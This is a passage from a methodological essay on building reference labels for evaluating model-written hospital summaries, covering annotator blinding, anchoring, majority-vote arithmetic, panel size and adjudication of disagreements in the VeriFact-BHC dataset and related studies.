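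Removing the author's name may not be enough, because style can reveal who wrote the text. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, researchers prepared answers about bone stress injuries for five experts by putting them all in a standard format and cutting the reference lists and the opening and closing phrases typical of particular models. In VeriFact-BHC, the atomic claims are fairly well disguised because one language model rewrote both authors' texts. The sentences are not disguised, so a clinician who sees a fragment full of abbreviations can guess that a doctor wrote it.

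Because of the blinding in VeriFact-BHC, annotators saw statements one at a time, without the surrounding text. The instructions also told them not to assume any connection between neighbouring statements. This prevents a verdict on one claim from affecting the next, but it also removes context that can change a claim's meaning. The sample screen that Chung and colleagues publish shows the claim "She was started on Aspirin." Suppose the woman had taken aspirin at home for years, and doctors paused it for a procedure and then resumed it. The original paragraph might make clear that "started" meant "restarted", but the claim looks wrong without that context.

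Showing annotators the original sentence, as the guideline above recommends, restores the context but weakens the blinding. If the panel is mainly meant to compare doctors with a model, annotators could first judge the claim alone, then see the sentence and revise their verdict or mark the claim Invalid. Keeping both verdicts would also show how often context changes the label. The extra step takes time, so a panel checking only one model's output can skip it and show the sentence from the start.

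### The chart and the labelling screen

The clinicians read each chart as a PDF, with a table of contents listing every note's date, type and page. They could search it with any PDF reader, which roughly resembles how doctors look things up in a hospital record system. The PDF contained the same notes that the VeriFact software searched.

Text search finds only the words the annotator types. A search for "heart attack" misses "MI" and "NSTEMI", so an empty result is weak grounds for the label Not Addressed. The records were also de-identified, with placeholders in place of names and dates. Chung and colleagues report that these placeholders obscured the meaning of some text and led to wrong labels.

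The labelling screen showed the patient's admission and discharge times, a link to the PDF, the definitions and the three verdicts, each with a number key. An optional "Uncertain/unclear" box and a space for comments appeared below. Annotators did not have to record which note they based a verdict on. Requiring a note number for every Supported or Not Supported verdict would slow them down, but it would let a reviewer check a disputed label without searching the whole chart again. It would also discourage annotators from relying on memory, which is tempting after a hundred statements about the same patient.

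Time limits also affect what reviewers can check. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* reports a New York University trial of model-drafted hospital courses in which reviewers had ten minutes for each patient's record. VeriFact's annotators averaged more than five hours per patient, although they had far more individual verdicts to give. Ten minutes may be enough to spot a glaring error, but not to establish that a detail appears nowhere in 9,000 words of notes.

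### Checking the work as it comes in

Annotators can tire during long labelling jobs, and a majority vote can hide the resulting errors. To detect this, researchers can mix in statements whose labels they settled during the pilot, or show an annotator the same statement twice, some days apart. If an annotator often contradicts their own earlier labels, there is a problem even if their agreement with colleagues looks normal.

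VeriFact-BHC happens to contain repeats of this kind. According to Chung and colleagues, the dataset keeps both copies when the same wording comes from two different documents. If the doctor and the model both produced "The patient had a history of atrial fibrillation", the same three clinicians labelled it twice. Comparing the two verdicts would estimate each clinician's consistency without any extra labelling, although simple histories like this one would make clinicians look more consistent than they are.

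The labelling software also recorded how long annotators took over each verdict. A run of two-second verdicts is worth reviewing if the annotator has just opened the patient's chart, but two seconds may be enough later, once they know the chart.

### Showing a suggested label first

Labelling goes faster if a model proposes a verdict and the clinician only corrects it, but the clinician may anchor, or stay too close to the first answer they see. Anchoring is particularly serious when the labels will be used to test an automatic judge. If clinicians leave the judge's mistakes uncorrected, those mistakes become part of the reference labels and are scored as correct.

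Zhang and colleagues' reviewers produced the reference answers by correcting the errors they found in ChatGPT's list of test scores and dates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour ChatGPT, but consider the reference valid for evaluating other models. I doubt that it is fully fair to those models, because wherever reviewers overlooked a mistake by ChatGPT, ChatGPT got credit for it and any model that gave the right answer lost credit. On the MMSE, ChatGPT was accurate for 82.9% of notes and Meta's Llama 2 for 66.4%. That difference is large enough that ChatGPT was probably better, but the true size of the gap is uncertain.

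The reviewers' disagreements suggest that anchoring would do most harm when clinicians check for omissions. Two people reviewed each of 309 notes. They disagreed about the correctness of ChatGPT's MMSE answers in 9 notes and about their completeness in 40. A reviewer can check a listed score by finding one passage, but has to read the whole note to notice a missing one. A suggested verdict of Not Addressed creates the same problem, because the clinician can refute it only by searching for something the model missed.

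Zhang and colleagues also calculated agreement with ChatGPT as a third rater. For MMSE scores, chance-corrected agreement was 0.84 between the two human reviewers and 0.94 when ChatGPT was included, so the reviewers agreed with ChatGPT more than with each other. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if ChatGPT was usually right and the reviewers made occasional mistakes. For MMSE dates, agreement fell from 0.93 to 0.87, which shows that the reviewers did reject some of ChatGPT's answers. Measuring anchoring would require an experiment in which reviewers see suggestions for a random half of the statements, with some suggestions deliberately wrong.

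In VeriFact-BHC, clinicians gave their verdicts without seeing suggested labels. The clinician who checked whether statements were valid assertions started from a model's labels, so anchoring is more likely to have affected the validity figures than the verdicts.

It is safer to bring in the model after the clinicians have committed to their labels. Berman and colleagues found that their software had found some genuine mentions of disease that the physicians had missed, and they reported its performance against both the original and the corrected labels. The differences were small. For sentences mentioning stroke, the share the software found rose from 85.7% to 86.1%. The correction could only raise the software's scores, because it covered only mentions the software had found. A fair review would also include a random sample of the statements on which the software and clinicians agreed.

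### What to write down

Two published checklists cover much of what readers need to judge a panel. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to provide "specific annotation guidelines with examples". They also ask for the number of annotators, their background and experience, the share of the data that more than one person labelled, the agreement between annotators, and the characteristics of any model that helped. *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* has a shorter item covering guidelines, experience and agreement.

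TRIPOD-LLM has no item on blinding, but Tam and colleagues cover it in QUEST, a framework for planning and running human evaluations. They recommend that researchers hide the source of the text from evaluators and document how they did it. They also want evaluators to have a checklist that defines every answer option, but found that few studies reported one. Because reporting was poor, they could not tell whether evaluators had received adequate training.

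The table compares these recommendations with what the VeriFact preprint reports.

| What to report | Who asks for it | VeriFact-BHC |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' background and experience | Gallifant and colleagues; *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* | Specialties, average years of practice and of using electronic records |
| Labelling instructions | All three | Definitions, a flowchart and a picture of the screen |
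| Overlap and agreement | Gallifant and colleagues | Three annotators per statement, with agreement by author and unit of text |
| Blinding | Tam and colleagues | Author and unit hidden |
| Models that helped with labelling | Gallifant and colleagues | None for verdicts; one drafted the validity labels |
| Training | Tam and colleagues | None described |

Researchers should also state whether any annotators helped to build the system under test. Chung and colleagues disclose that their annotators were authors, but not which of them worked on the software. Readers would also want to know how many annotators were still in training, since panels with very different mixes of experience could all average five years in practice.

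The individual clinicians' verdicts are the most useful thing to publish. Chung and colleagues release them with the adjudicated labels and the chart PDFs that annotators used. Anyone with access to the dataset who doubts a reference label can see how the three clinicians voted and check the same chart.

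## How many annotators each statement needs

Three clinicians labelled every statement in VeriFact-BHC, which took three times the work of having one clinician label each. Taking a vote removes one clinician's occasional mistakes, but not mistakes that all three make. It can also discard a correct objection if only one clinician notices an error.

### From one annotator to three

If only one annotator labels each statement, nobody can tell how reliable the labels are. If an automatic judge disagrees with a label, either the judge or the annotator could be wrong.

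A second annotator reveals disagreement. Suppose each verdict is either supported or unsupported, and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right on 81% of statements and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, and about 99% of the labels they agree on are correct. They disagree on the other 18%, and their verdicts alone don't show who is right.

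A third annotator breaks these ties. If the first two agree, a third vote can't change the result, so researchers could ask for it only when the first two differ. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) mentions this strategy as a possible improvement on fixed panels. In the example, it would take 2.18 verdicts per statement instead of three and produce the same labels. But if the first two annotators both accept a false claim, nobody asks the third, who might have objected. The strategy is also a poor fit for chart review, because the third clinician would have to read a whole chart to judge a few disputed statements.

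### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Let p be the probability that an annotator gives the right verdict. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. Adding these gives the accuracy of the majority:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

For p = 0.90 this is 0.81 × 1.20 = 0.972. For p = 0.94 it is 0.990.

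The second value is roughly what the VeriFact-BHC figures imply. Chung and colleagues found that pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims from model-written text. Two annotators who each have accuracy p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 88.7% when p is 0.94. The formula assumes that there are only two possible verdicts and that the clinicians made their mistakes independently. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they would agree more often, and their accuracy could be lower than 0.94.

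Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for any odd number of annotators. It produces these numbers of wrong labels per 1,000 statements:

| Annotators per statement | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 94% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 28 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.4 |

At 90% accuracy, going from one annotator to three removes 72 wrong labels per 1,000 statements. Going from three to five removes about 19 more, and from five to seven about 6, though each step requires two more verdicts per statement. If the annotators are accurate, a panel of seven, like the physicians who served as the reference in MedFactEval, is therefore hard to justify by this arithmetic alone.

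Annotators also differ in skill, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Sheng and colleagues calculate the majority's accuracy for three annotators whose skills are evenly spaced. If the annotators are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the majority is right 91% of the time. With 75%, 80% and 85%, the majority reaches about 90% and beats all three. Researchers rarely know in advance who the best annotator is, which is a good reason to vote anyway. But when judging a statement requires a specialist's knowledge, two generalists can outvote the one specialist.

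### When most annotators miss an error

The formula assumes that p is the same for every statement, which is almost certainly false in chart review. Confirming that a patient has COPD takes one search, while noticing that a summary gives the wrong reason for an intubation may depend on a single line in a nursing note.

Let r be the probability that an annotator notices a particular error. By the same formula, the probability that a majority of three notices it is r²(3 − 2r), which is smaller than r when r is below one half. At r = 0.4, one annotator catches 40% of such errors, while a majority of three catches 35%, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of seven 29%. Sheng and colleagues point out this reversal for annotators who are usually wrong, but it applies equally to good annotators on the statements they find hard.

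The alternative is to flag any statement that at least one annotator marked as unsupported. If three annotators each independently miss 60% of errors, all three miss the same error 21.6% of the time (0.6³), so this rule catches 78% of errors.

Adding annotators also adds false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are real errors with r = 0.4, and that each annotator wrongly marks 5% of the 900 sound statements.

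| Rule | Real errors flagged | Sound statements flagged | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 40 | 45 | 8.5% |
| Majority of three | 35 | 7 | 4.2% |
| Any one of three | 78 | 128 | 20.7% |

Most of the statements the majority flags are errors, but majority voting would give an error rate less than half the true 10%. The any-mark rule would give twice the true rate. The single annotator's estimate is closest only because missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out.

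These annotators give the right verdict 89.5% of the time overall, close to the 90% in the earlier table. The formula would predict about 97% accuracy for their majority vote, but it is actually 93%, because voting corrects errors on sound statements but adds errors on false ones. Dorner and Hardt describe the extreme case, where annotators are always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, so voting does not improve accuracy.

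The rule should depend on what the labels are for. A majority vote is better for deciding which statements to call established errors. If a missed error could harm a patient, the any-mark rule is better for choosing which statements to recheck, since a reviewer would have to look at 207 statements instead of 1,000.

In VeriFact-BHC, the any-mark rule would flag 3,402 of the preprint's 13,290 statements, or 26%, because at least one clinician chose Not Supported for each. All three clinicians must have chosen Not Supported for only about 4–8% of the 3,402. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 31–34% of the verdicts for these statements, and a two-to-one vote already produces 33%, since one pair in three agrees. The estimate also allows for the 478 three-way splits, where no pair agrees. Some of the lone objections will have been careless and others will have come from the one clinician who found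 the right note, but the counts don't show which are which.

### Mistakes the whole panel shares

Voting works because independent annotators make mistakes on different statements, but clinicians with similar training who search the same PDF will often make mistakes on the same ones.

If all three annotators search for "heart attack" and the notes mention only "NSTEMI", they may all wrongly choose Not Addressed.

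An ambiguous guideline has a similar effect. If 60% of clinicians would accept a claim about an aspirin dose when the notes mention only aspirin, a majority of three would accept it 65% of the time, and a larger panel would do so more often, even though the researchers meant it to count as partial support. *KαLOS finds Consensus*, a 2026 paper on measuring agreement between people who label images, simulated groups of annotators who follow different conventions. It reports that agreement rose steeply with the first few annotators and levelled off beyond six to eight, but fell when two sizeable groups followed opposing conventions, even in a larger panel.

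The panel also shares any gap in the chart, and more annotators can't make up for the ward notes that MIMIC-III lacks.

If all annotators make the same mistake on even a few statements, this limits how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 10% of statements, and all of them are wrong together on 4%. If their other errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 95% of the time, compared with 97% if all their errors were independent. Adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 96%.

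Agreement among annotators doesn't show that a statement was easy. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) studied lay workers who marked the patients, treatments and outcomes in abstracts of clinical trials. The researchers scored each sentence's difficulty by how far the workers' marks differed from a reference, which for most sentences was a model's prediction. These scores correlated only weakly (0.30 to 0.34) with disagreement among the workers. In many sentences, the model marked a phrase that no worker had marked. Some of these were the model's mistakes, but others were in hard sentences where every worker had missed the phrase.

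Adding more annotators of the same kind won't expose such mistakes. It is more useful to give one annotator a different way to find the evidence, such as reading the chart from start to finish or checking a list of synonyms for each search.

### Three verdicts and no majority

With two possible verdicts, three votes always produce a majority. With Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed, each annotator can choose a different one.

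If annotators are right 90% of the time and divide their mistakes evenly between the two wrong verdicts, three annotators will give three different verdicts on 1.35% of statements (6 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05, because three people can hold three different verdicts in six ways). The chance rises quickly on difficult statements. If annotators choose the right verdict half the time and each wrong verdict a quarter of the time, 19% of statements split three ways. In the VeriFact preprint, 3.6% of statements split three ways.

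In the 90% example, the right verdict fails to win a majority on 2.8% of statements. About half of these are three-way splits, which take extra work to settle, but researchers can see them and send them for adjudication. In the other half, two annotators make the same mistake, so the wrong verdict wins the majority and the error isn't flagged.

Larger panels don't guarantee a majority, since five annotators can split two, two and one. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand whether to accept the most common verdict or require more than half of the votes.

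### More labels or more statements

A fixed number of verdicts can cover many statements once or fewer statements several times. Suppose researchers want to compare two summarizers and can collect 3,000 verdicts for each. Summarizer A's true error rate is 10% and B's is 14%. Annotators are right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect statements, and their mistakes are independent.

| | 3,000 statements, one label each | 1,000 statements, three labels each |
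|---|---|---|
| Apparent error rate of A (true rate 10%) | 18.0% | 12.2% |
| Apparent error rate of B (true rate 14%) | 21.2% | 16.0% |
| Apparent difference | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

Using one label per statement greatly overstates both error rates, because an annotator who wrongly rejects 10% of the supported statements adds 9 points to A's rate. Labelling more statements would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Three labels per statement are clearly better than one for estimating an error rate.

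But single labels are better for deciding which summarizer makes fewer errors. The overstatement affects both summarizers, and the larger sample increases the difference between them from 2.4 to 3.1 standard errors.

Dorner and Hardt prove a similar result for comparing two classifiers, programs that assign each item one of two labels, such as automatic judges that label statements as supported or unsupported. With a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. In a simplified version of their argument, a three-person vote strengthens the evidence from each item by a factor of at most 1.5, while labelling three times as many items strengthens the overall evidence by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The proof covers only large budgets, but single labels also did better in nearly five billion numerical combinations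 that they checked for smaller budgets.

The theorem requires every item's labels to be right more often than chance, and errors that most clinicians miss break this condition. Suppose one judge catches subtle errors and another misses the same ones the clinicians miss. The labels will then mark the better judge wrong and the worse one right. Voting over repeated labels can correct a bias towards the worse classifier when annotators are still usually right, but it strengthens the bias when they usually miss the error. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for researchers who need a precise error rate, as in the example above, and for cases where items are expensive to obtain.

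In 2008, Sheng and colleagues first analysed the trade-off between labelling more examples and collecting more labels per example, focusing on the cost of examples. They simulated annotators labelling 12 datasets to train classifiers. Even when new examples were free, the better choice depended on the annotators' accuracy. On a mushroom dataset, relabelling 100 existing examples beat adding new ones when annotators were right 60% of the time, but adding new examples to an initial 50 was better when they were right 80% of the time. Relabelling became more attractive as the price of a new example rose, because researchers pay for an example once, however many people label it.

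In chart review, every additional annotator has to learn the patient's chart from scratch. Once they know it, labeling more statements about that patient takes little extra time, but those statements add less information than statements about new patients. The choice is therefore between more annotators per statement and more patients.

Other experiments, none involving charts, also favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid online workers to judge whether descriptions of a neural network's internal units matched images. Two ratings per image were best for most budgets, and one was enough when a good model supplied a first estimate. *Partial-Revelation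 Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations that people had labelled for emotion. A second extra vote on an item improved predictions by only 32–38% as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant, but the paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

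Some recent work recommends many more labels per item, mostly because it has a different goal. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five datasets, on subjects such as toxic comments and offensive language, to simulate comparisons between models. When they scored models against the most common label, one or very few responses per item usually worked best. In one simulation with 2,500 responses, the better model won 86% of the time with one response per item on 2,500 items, but only 65% with ten per item on 250. When they scored how closely a model reproduced the whole spread of human answers, the best designs usually had more than ten responses per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues similarly found that up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible.

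Most statements about a patient's chart have a better answer and a worse one, so when annotators disagree, one of them has usually missed something. Whether a comment is offensive, by contrast, depends partly on who reads it, so the spread of answers is worth measuring. Some chart statements also require inference, such as deciding how weak a heart has to be before "severe cardiac disease" is a fair description. With three annotators, a label of Supported can mean a vote of 3–0 or 2–1, and three verdicts are too few to measure the spread of opinion on a single statement. Collecting ten or more verdicts per statement would be feasible for a few dozen borderline statements, but not for a whole dataset.

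These studies may also understate how many annotators a project needs, because many simulations treat each response as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for strict annotators being strict on every item. The best number of annotators per item then rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset about chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 on one about toxicity. Giving separate batches of items to separate groups of annotators also increased the variation in results. The same could happen in VeriFact-BHC, where a different group of three clinicians usually labelled each patient's statements.

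### Labelling a subset several times

A common compromise is to have one annotator label most items and several label a subset. Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels per item on a small sample to find ambiguities in the task, then switching to one label per item.

Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, used this design for Japanese primary-care notes. Three physicians each labelled the same 216 notes for symptoms and vaccinations, and a single physician labelled each of the rest. This took about half as much work as having all three label all 802 notes. The physicians agreed 93.9% of the time on yes-or-no symptoms. Comparing their labels also showed that they defined fever differently when nobody had measured a temperature, which single labels would not have revealed.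 They then agreed on one definition and applied it to the final labels.

Agreement on the overlapping notes can't show which of the single labels on other notes are wrong. Yoshihara and colleagues tested their models on 151 notes, of which 106 had one annotator and 45 had three. The models performed about equally well on both groups, which is reassuring, but with groups this small only a large difference would have been obvious. The overlapping notes were also a pilot, so agreement on them partly reflects definitions that the physicians later changed, and it can't show whether anyone became careless towards the end. A random sample from the whole labelling period would be better for detecting carelessness, with annotators unaware of which items overlap.

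Small overlaps also contain few false statements. Suppose researchers collect 3,000 verdicts by labelling 300 statements three times and another 2,100 once. If 10% of the statements are false, the overlap contains about 30 false ones. An estimate of how often one annotator notices false statements would then have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if the researchers knew which 30 were false.

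Researchers could use the overlap to correct the error rate from the single labels, by measuring how much the rate falls when they replace one verdict with a majority vote. With the 90% accurate annotators from the earlier example, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Labelling 1,000 statements three times would take the same number of verdicts and give a standard error of 1.0 point. The compromise is therefore a poor choice if researchers only want the error rate. It makes more sense when they also need many labelled statements for another purpose, such as training a checker.

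Researchers also have to choose which statements more than one annotator will label. In VeriFact-BHC, 300 statements are little more than two patients' worth, which is too few patients to represent all hundred. Ten statements from each of 30 patients would be far more representative, but the additional annotators would have to search 30 charts to label them.

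## Settling disagreements

The three clinicians who labelled each statement in VeriFact-BHC gave the same verdict about two thirds of the time. That left more than 4,400 disputed statements, and a dataset with one reference label per statement needs a procedure for settling them. Researchers can count votes, ask a senior colleague to decide, bring in new reviewers, have the clinicians discuss the statement, or use a statistical model that gives reliable annotators more weight. These procedures can produce different labels from the same verdicts, and some don't require anyone to recheck the chart.

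### VeriFact's rule

Chung and colleagues settled each statement in up to three steps:

1. If at least two of the three clinicians chose the same verdict, it became the reference label.
2. If all three chose different verdicts, two further clinicians labelled the statement independently. If they agreed, their verdict became the label.
3. If those two disagreed, a third clinician joined them, and they discussed the statement until they reached a consensus.

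In the preprint, 478 of the 13,290 statements (3.6%) went beyond step 1. After a three-way split each verdict has one vote, so two new clinicians who agree give one verdict three votes out of five, which makes step 2 a majority vote with a larger panel. Clinicians compare their reasons only in step 3. The same two people reviewed all 478 statements, so any habit they shared, such as treating a missing dose as partial support, could affect all of these labels.

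Xie and colleagues used a similar rule for their epilepsy notes, except that two of the authors worked together from the start to settle passages without a majority.

Voting is quick, and anyone who has the verdicts can repeat the count. It also gives a recently qualified doctor as much say as a head of department. But when two clinicians outvote a third, nobody checks whether the third found something in the chart that the other two missed.

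### The disputes that nobody reviewed

Chung and colleagues do not report how many labels rest on a 2–1 vote, but their published figures are enough to work it out. Let s be the share of statements with a 2–1 vote and t the share with a three-way split. Three clinicians form three pairs. All three pairs agree on a unanimous statement, one pair agrees on a 2–1 statement, and none agrees on a three-way split. Pairwise agreement A is therefore

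A = (1 − s − t) + s/3

which rearranges to

s = 1.5 × (1 − A − t)

The preprint gives A for each kind of text, but t only for the whole dataset. Setting t to zero gives the largest possible share of 2–1 votes for each kind of text.

| Statements | Pairwise agreement | Largest possible share of 2–1 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims from model-written text | 88.5% | 17% |
| Sentences from model-written text | 84.7% | 23% |
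| Atomic claims from doctor-written text | 73.3% | 40% |
| Sentences from doctor-written text | 66.6% | 50% |

The true shares are somewhat lower, because each percentage point of three-way splits takes 1.5 points off the figure in the last column.

The number of statements with a 2–1 vote can be calculated exactly for the whole dataset. At least one clinician chose Supported for 10,835 statements, Not Supported for 3,402 and Not Addressed for 3,979. These add up to 18,216, which counts each unanimous statement once, each 2–1 statement twice and each three-way split three times. The sum exceeds the number of statements by 4,926. Subtracting two for each of the 478 three-way splits leaves 3,970 statements with a 2–1 vote, or 29.9% of the dataset. Under the rule, the 11% of disputed statements that split three ways went to further clinicians, and the majority vote settled the other 89%.

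If there are two possible verdicts and the annotators are equally accurate and independent, the majority in a 2–1 vote is right only as often as a single annotator would be, because one vote on each side cancels out. In practice, the majority is probably right less often, because difficult statements are more likely to split the panel.

In the previous section's imaginary panel, each member noticed 40% of errors and wrongly marked 5% of sound statements. In 1,000 statements, the majority missed 65 of the 100 errors. One annotator had objected to 43 of these, and nobody had objected to the other 22. Rechecking all 200 statements with a 2–1 vote could therefore recover those 43 errors. Accepting all lone objections without rechecking them would be a mistake, because about three quarters would be false alarms.

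Whether VeriFact's rule is too lax depends on what the labels are for. Chung and colleagues wanted the average clinician's judgement, and a 2–1 majority is a reasonable estimate of that. But if the label is meant to show whether the chart supports a claim, the majority is wrong when two clinicians miss the nurse's note about the intubation and outvote the one who found it. Having one reviewer recheck all 3,970 statements would have added about 10% to the panel's 39,870 verdicts.

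Under the published rule, ticking the "Uncertain/unclear" box did not trigger a review. If two clinicians chose Supported and both ticked the box, Supported still became the reference label.

### A senior reviewer

Sending every disagreement to one experienced clinician ensures that each gets another review. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues did this with CREOLA, a platform they built for labelling model-written notes. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from 25 primary-care consultations, varying the instructions and workflow over 18 experiments. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each sentence against the transcript of the visit. If they disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience made the final decision.

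The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of them as major because they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The rate is an average over good and bad set-ups, and one experiment, in which the model first had to extract a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191. The rate also isn't comparable with error rates for hospital courses, because a doctor could read a whole transcript, which had about 110 sentences on average, whereas VeriFact's annotators had to search a much longer chart.

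With two annotators and a senior reviewer, the reviewer checks every disagreement. If two members of the imaginary panel labelled the 1,000 statements, they would disagree on about 134. If the reviewer settled all of these correctly, they would find 64 of the 100 errors with 2,134 verdicts, compared with 35 errors and 3,000 verdicts for a majority of three. The improvement comes from looking at the disagreements again, so a careful junior doctor might do nearly as well as a senior reviewer. The reviewer would never see the other 36 errors, because both annotators would miss them.

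The main risk is that one person's threshold can determine the result, especially when errors are rare. Suppose each CREOLA doctor had wrongly flagged 1% of the supported sentences. The senior clinician would then have received about 250 false alarms, more than all the hallucinations in the study. If the senior clinician had accepted a fifth of them, the reported hallucination rate would have risen by about a quarter.

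Experience also helps more with some disputes than with others. A senior cardiologist is well placed to judge whether an ejection fraction of 23% amounts to severe heart disease, but has no special advantage in finding one line in a nursing note and may be less patient when looking for it.

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) described their senior reviewer's work in more detail in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*. They asked five questions about each of 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists answered each question from the patient's records and agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist reviewed the disagreements and sorted them by type. After this review, the researchers kept another 28.6% of the questions and excluded the remaining 6.2%.

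Most disagreements in the retained questions were harmless. In 39% the two answers were equivalent or interchangeable, and in 36% the difference had no clinical significance. Only 8%, or 12 questions, involved a clinically significant disagreement. Sorting disputes this way takes little extra effort once someone is reviewing them, and it shows readers how much the disagreements matter. Excluding questions is more doubtful, because it probably removes some of the hardest ones and makes the test easier.

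Some reference answers were still wrong after the review. The same haematologist later examined 115 answers on which the software being tested differed from the reference. In 11 of them the software was right and the reference was wrong, and in another 39 both answers were defensible. This check would have missed any mistakes that the software shared with the reference.

### Reviewing only the widest gaps

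Reviewing only the most serious disagreements takes less work, but researchers then need a good measure of seriousness. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, had two physicians score 360 model-written answers about patient cases on a 24-point scale. The physicians gave different scores to 125 answers. A third, more experienced physician reviewed only the 18 answers with the widest gaps, from three to eight points, and the third score replaced the average of the first two. The other 107 answers kept the average.

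This is reasonable for comparing models' average scores, since most of the gaps were only one or two points. But a small gap can reflect an important disagreement. A model earned one point for correctly judging the patient's need for hospital care, so two physicians who disagreed only about that would not have triggered a review.

Averaging doesn't work for support labels, because there is no midpoint between Supported and Not Supported. Researchers who can't review every 2–1 vote could start with the statements where a wrong label might conceal the most harm. A dispute about whether doctors stopped a blood thinner deserves review before one about whether the patient had nausea. Which labels are in dispute also matters, because a split between Supported and Not Supported changes the error rate, while a split between Not Supported and Not Addressed may change only the type of error.

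### What to show a new reviewer

New reviewers who work independently, like those in step 2 of VeriFact's rule, can't defer to a colleague or defend their own earlier verdict, but they may repeat the original mistake. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing an error, two working independently will both notice it only 16% of the time. They are also likely to disagree on hard cases. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), pairs of medical experts reviewed the same disputed passages from chatbot answers and disagreed on 19% of them.

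Showing reviewers what the annotators found makes searching the chart much easier, but it can also anchor them to the existing verdicts. A sensible compromise is to show the passages each side relied on, without names, verdicts or vote counts. A reviewer who sees "the patient was intubated for the procedure" next to the claim about septic shock can settle the dispute in a minute. This works only if the annotators recorded their evidence, which VeriFact's labelling screen did not require.

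### Discussion until consensus

Discussion lets an annotator show colleagues what they missed. Much of the evidence that this helps comes from studies of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that doctors grade from photographs of the eye. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority decisions with grades that retinal specialists had agreed on through discussion. The two differed most often because the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

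The comparison was partly circular, because the specialists' consensus served as the correct answer, so every difference counted against the majority. But the explanation is convincing for microaneurysms and for lines in a nursing note, since anyone can check them once a colleague has pointed them out. It is less convincing for a dispute over the word "severe", where the group may adopt the view of whoever argues best.

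Panels can discuss disagreements remotely. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, the grades from panels who worked through software closely matched those from the baseline procedure. Panels that also used a rubric of specific image features needed fewer rounds to agree. For charts, each clinician could fill in a similar form, citing a note and identifying the words in the claim that it contradicts. Researchers in eye imaging have not settled on one method, however. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets and reports methods including majority votes, discussions, repeated rounds of review and senior arbiters.

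In a recent test outside medicine, Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, had three people read 651 short descriptions of grants to American universities and decide whether each one gave research as the grant's purpose. They disagreed on 152 and then discussed those together. During the discussion they could see all three original labels, in shuffled order so that a label's position did not reveal who had given it.

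The group reached a unanimous decision on all 152 texts, but 53 of those decisions differed from the majority vote. It changed the answer to research in 46 of them and away from research in the other 7. After discussion, the group classed 67% of the disputed money as research, compared with 47% under a majority vote.

This shows that discussion can change the result substantially, but not that it makes the result more accurate, because there was no independent answer for comparison. The final labels matched one reader's original labels on 109 texts, and the other two readers' on 85 and 57. The reader with 109 matches had also initially labeled the most texts as research. That reader may have understood the instructions best or been the most persuasive, but Koomullil recorded no reasons for the decisions, so there is no way to tell.

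Hierarchy makes this problem worse in a hospital, where a resident may be reluctant to contradict their supervising consultant. The group can reduce the pressure by having everyone submit a verdict and a supporting passage before the discussion, asking the most junior member to speak first, and ending with a private vote. It should also be able to record a statement as unresolved, so that the last person holding out doesn't have to give in to end the discussion.

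### Weighting annotators by reliability

Researchers can also settle disputes without another review by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with errors in patient records, where nobody knows the true answers. If researchers knew the true labels, they could count each annotator's mistakes. If they knew how often each annotator made mistakes, they could work out the likely labels. The method alternates between the two:

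1. Start with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote.
2. Estimate how common each label is, and how often each annotator gives each verdict when a given label is correct.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each label for every statement.
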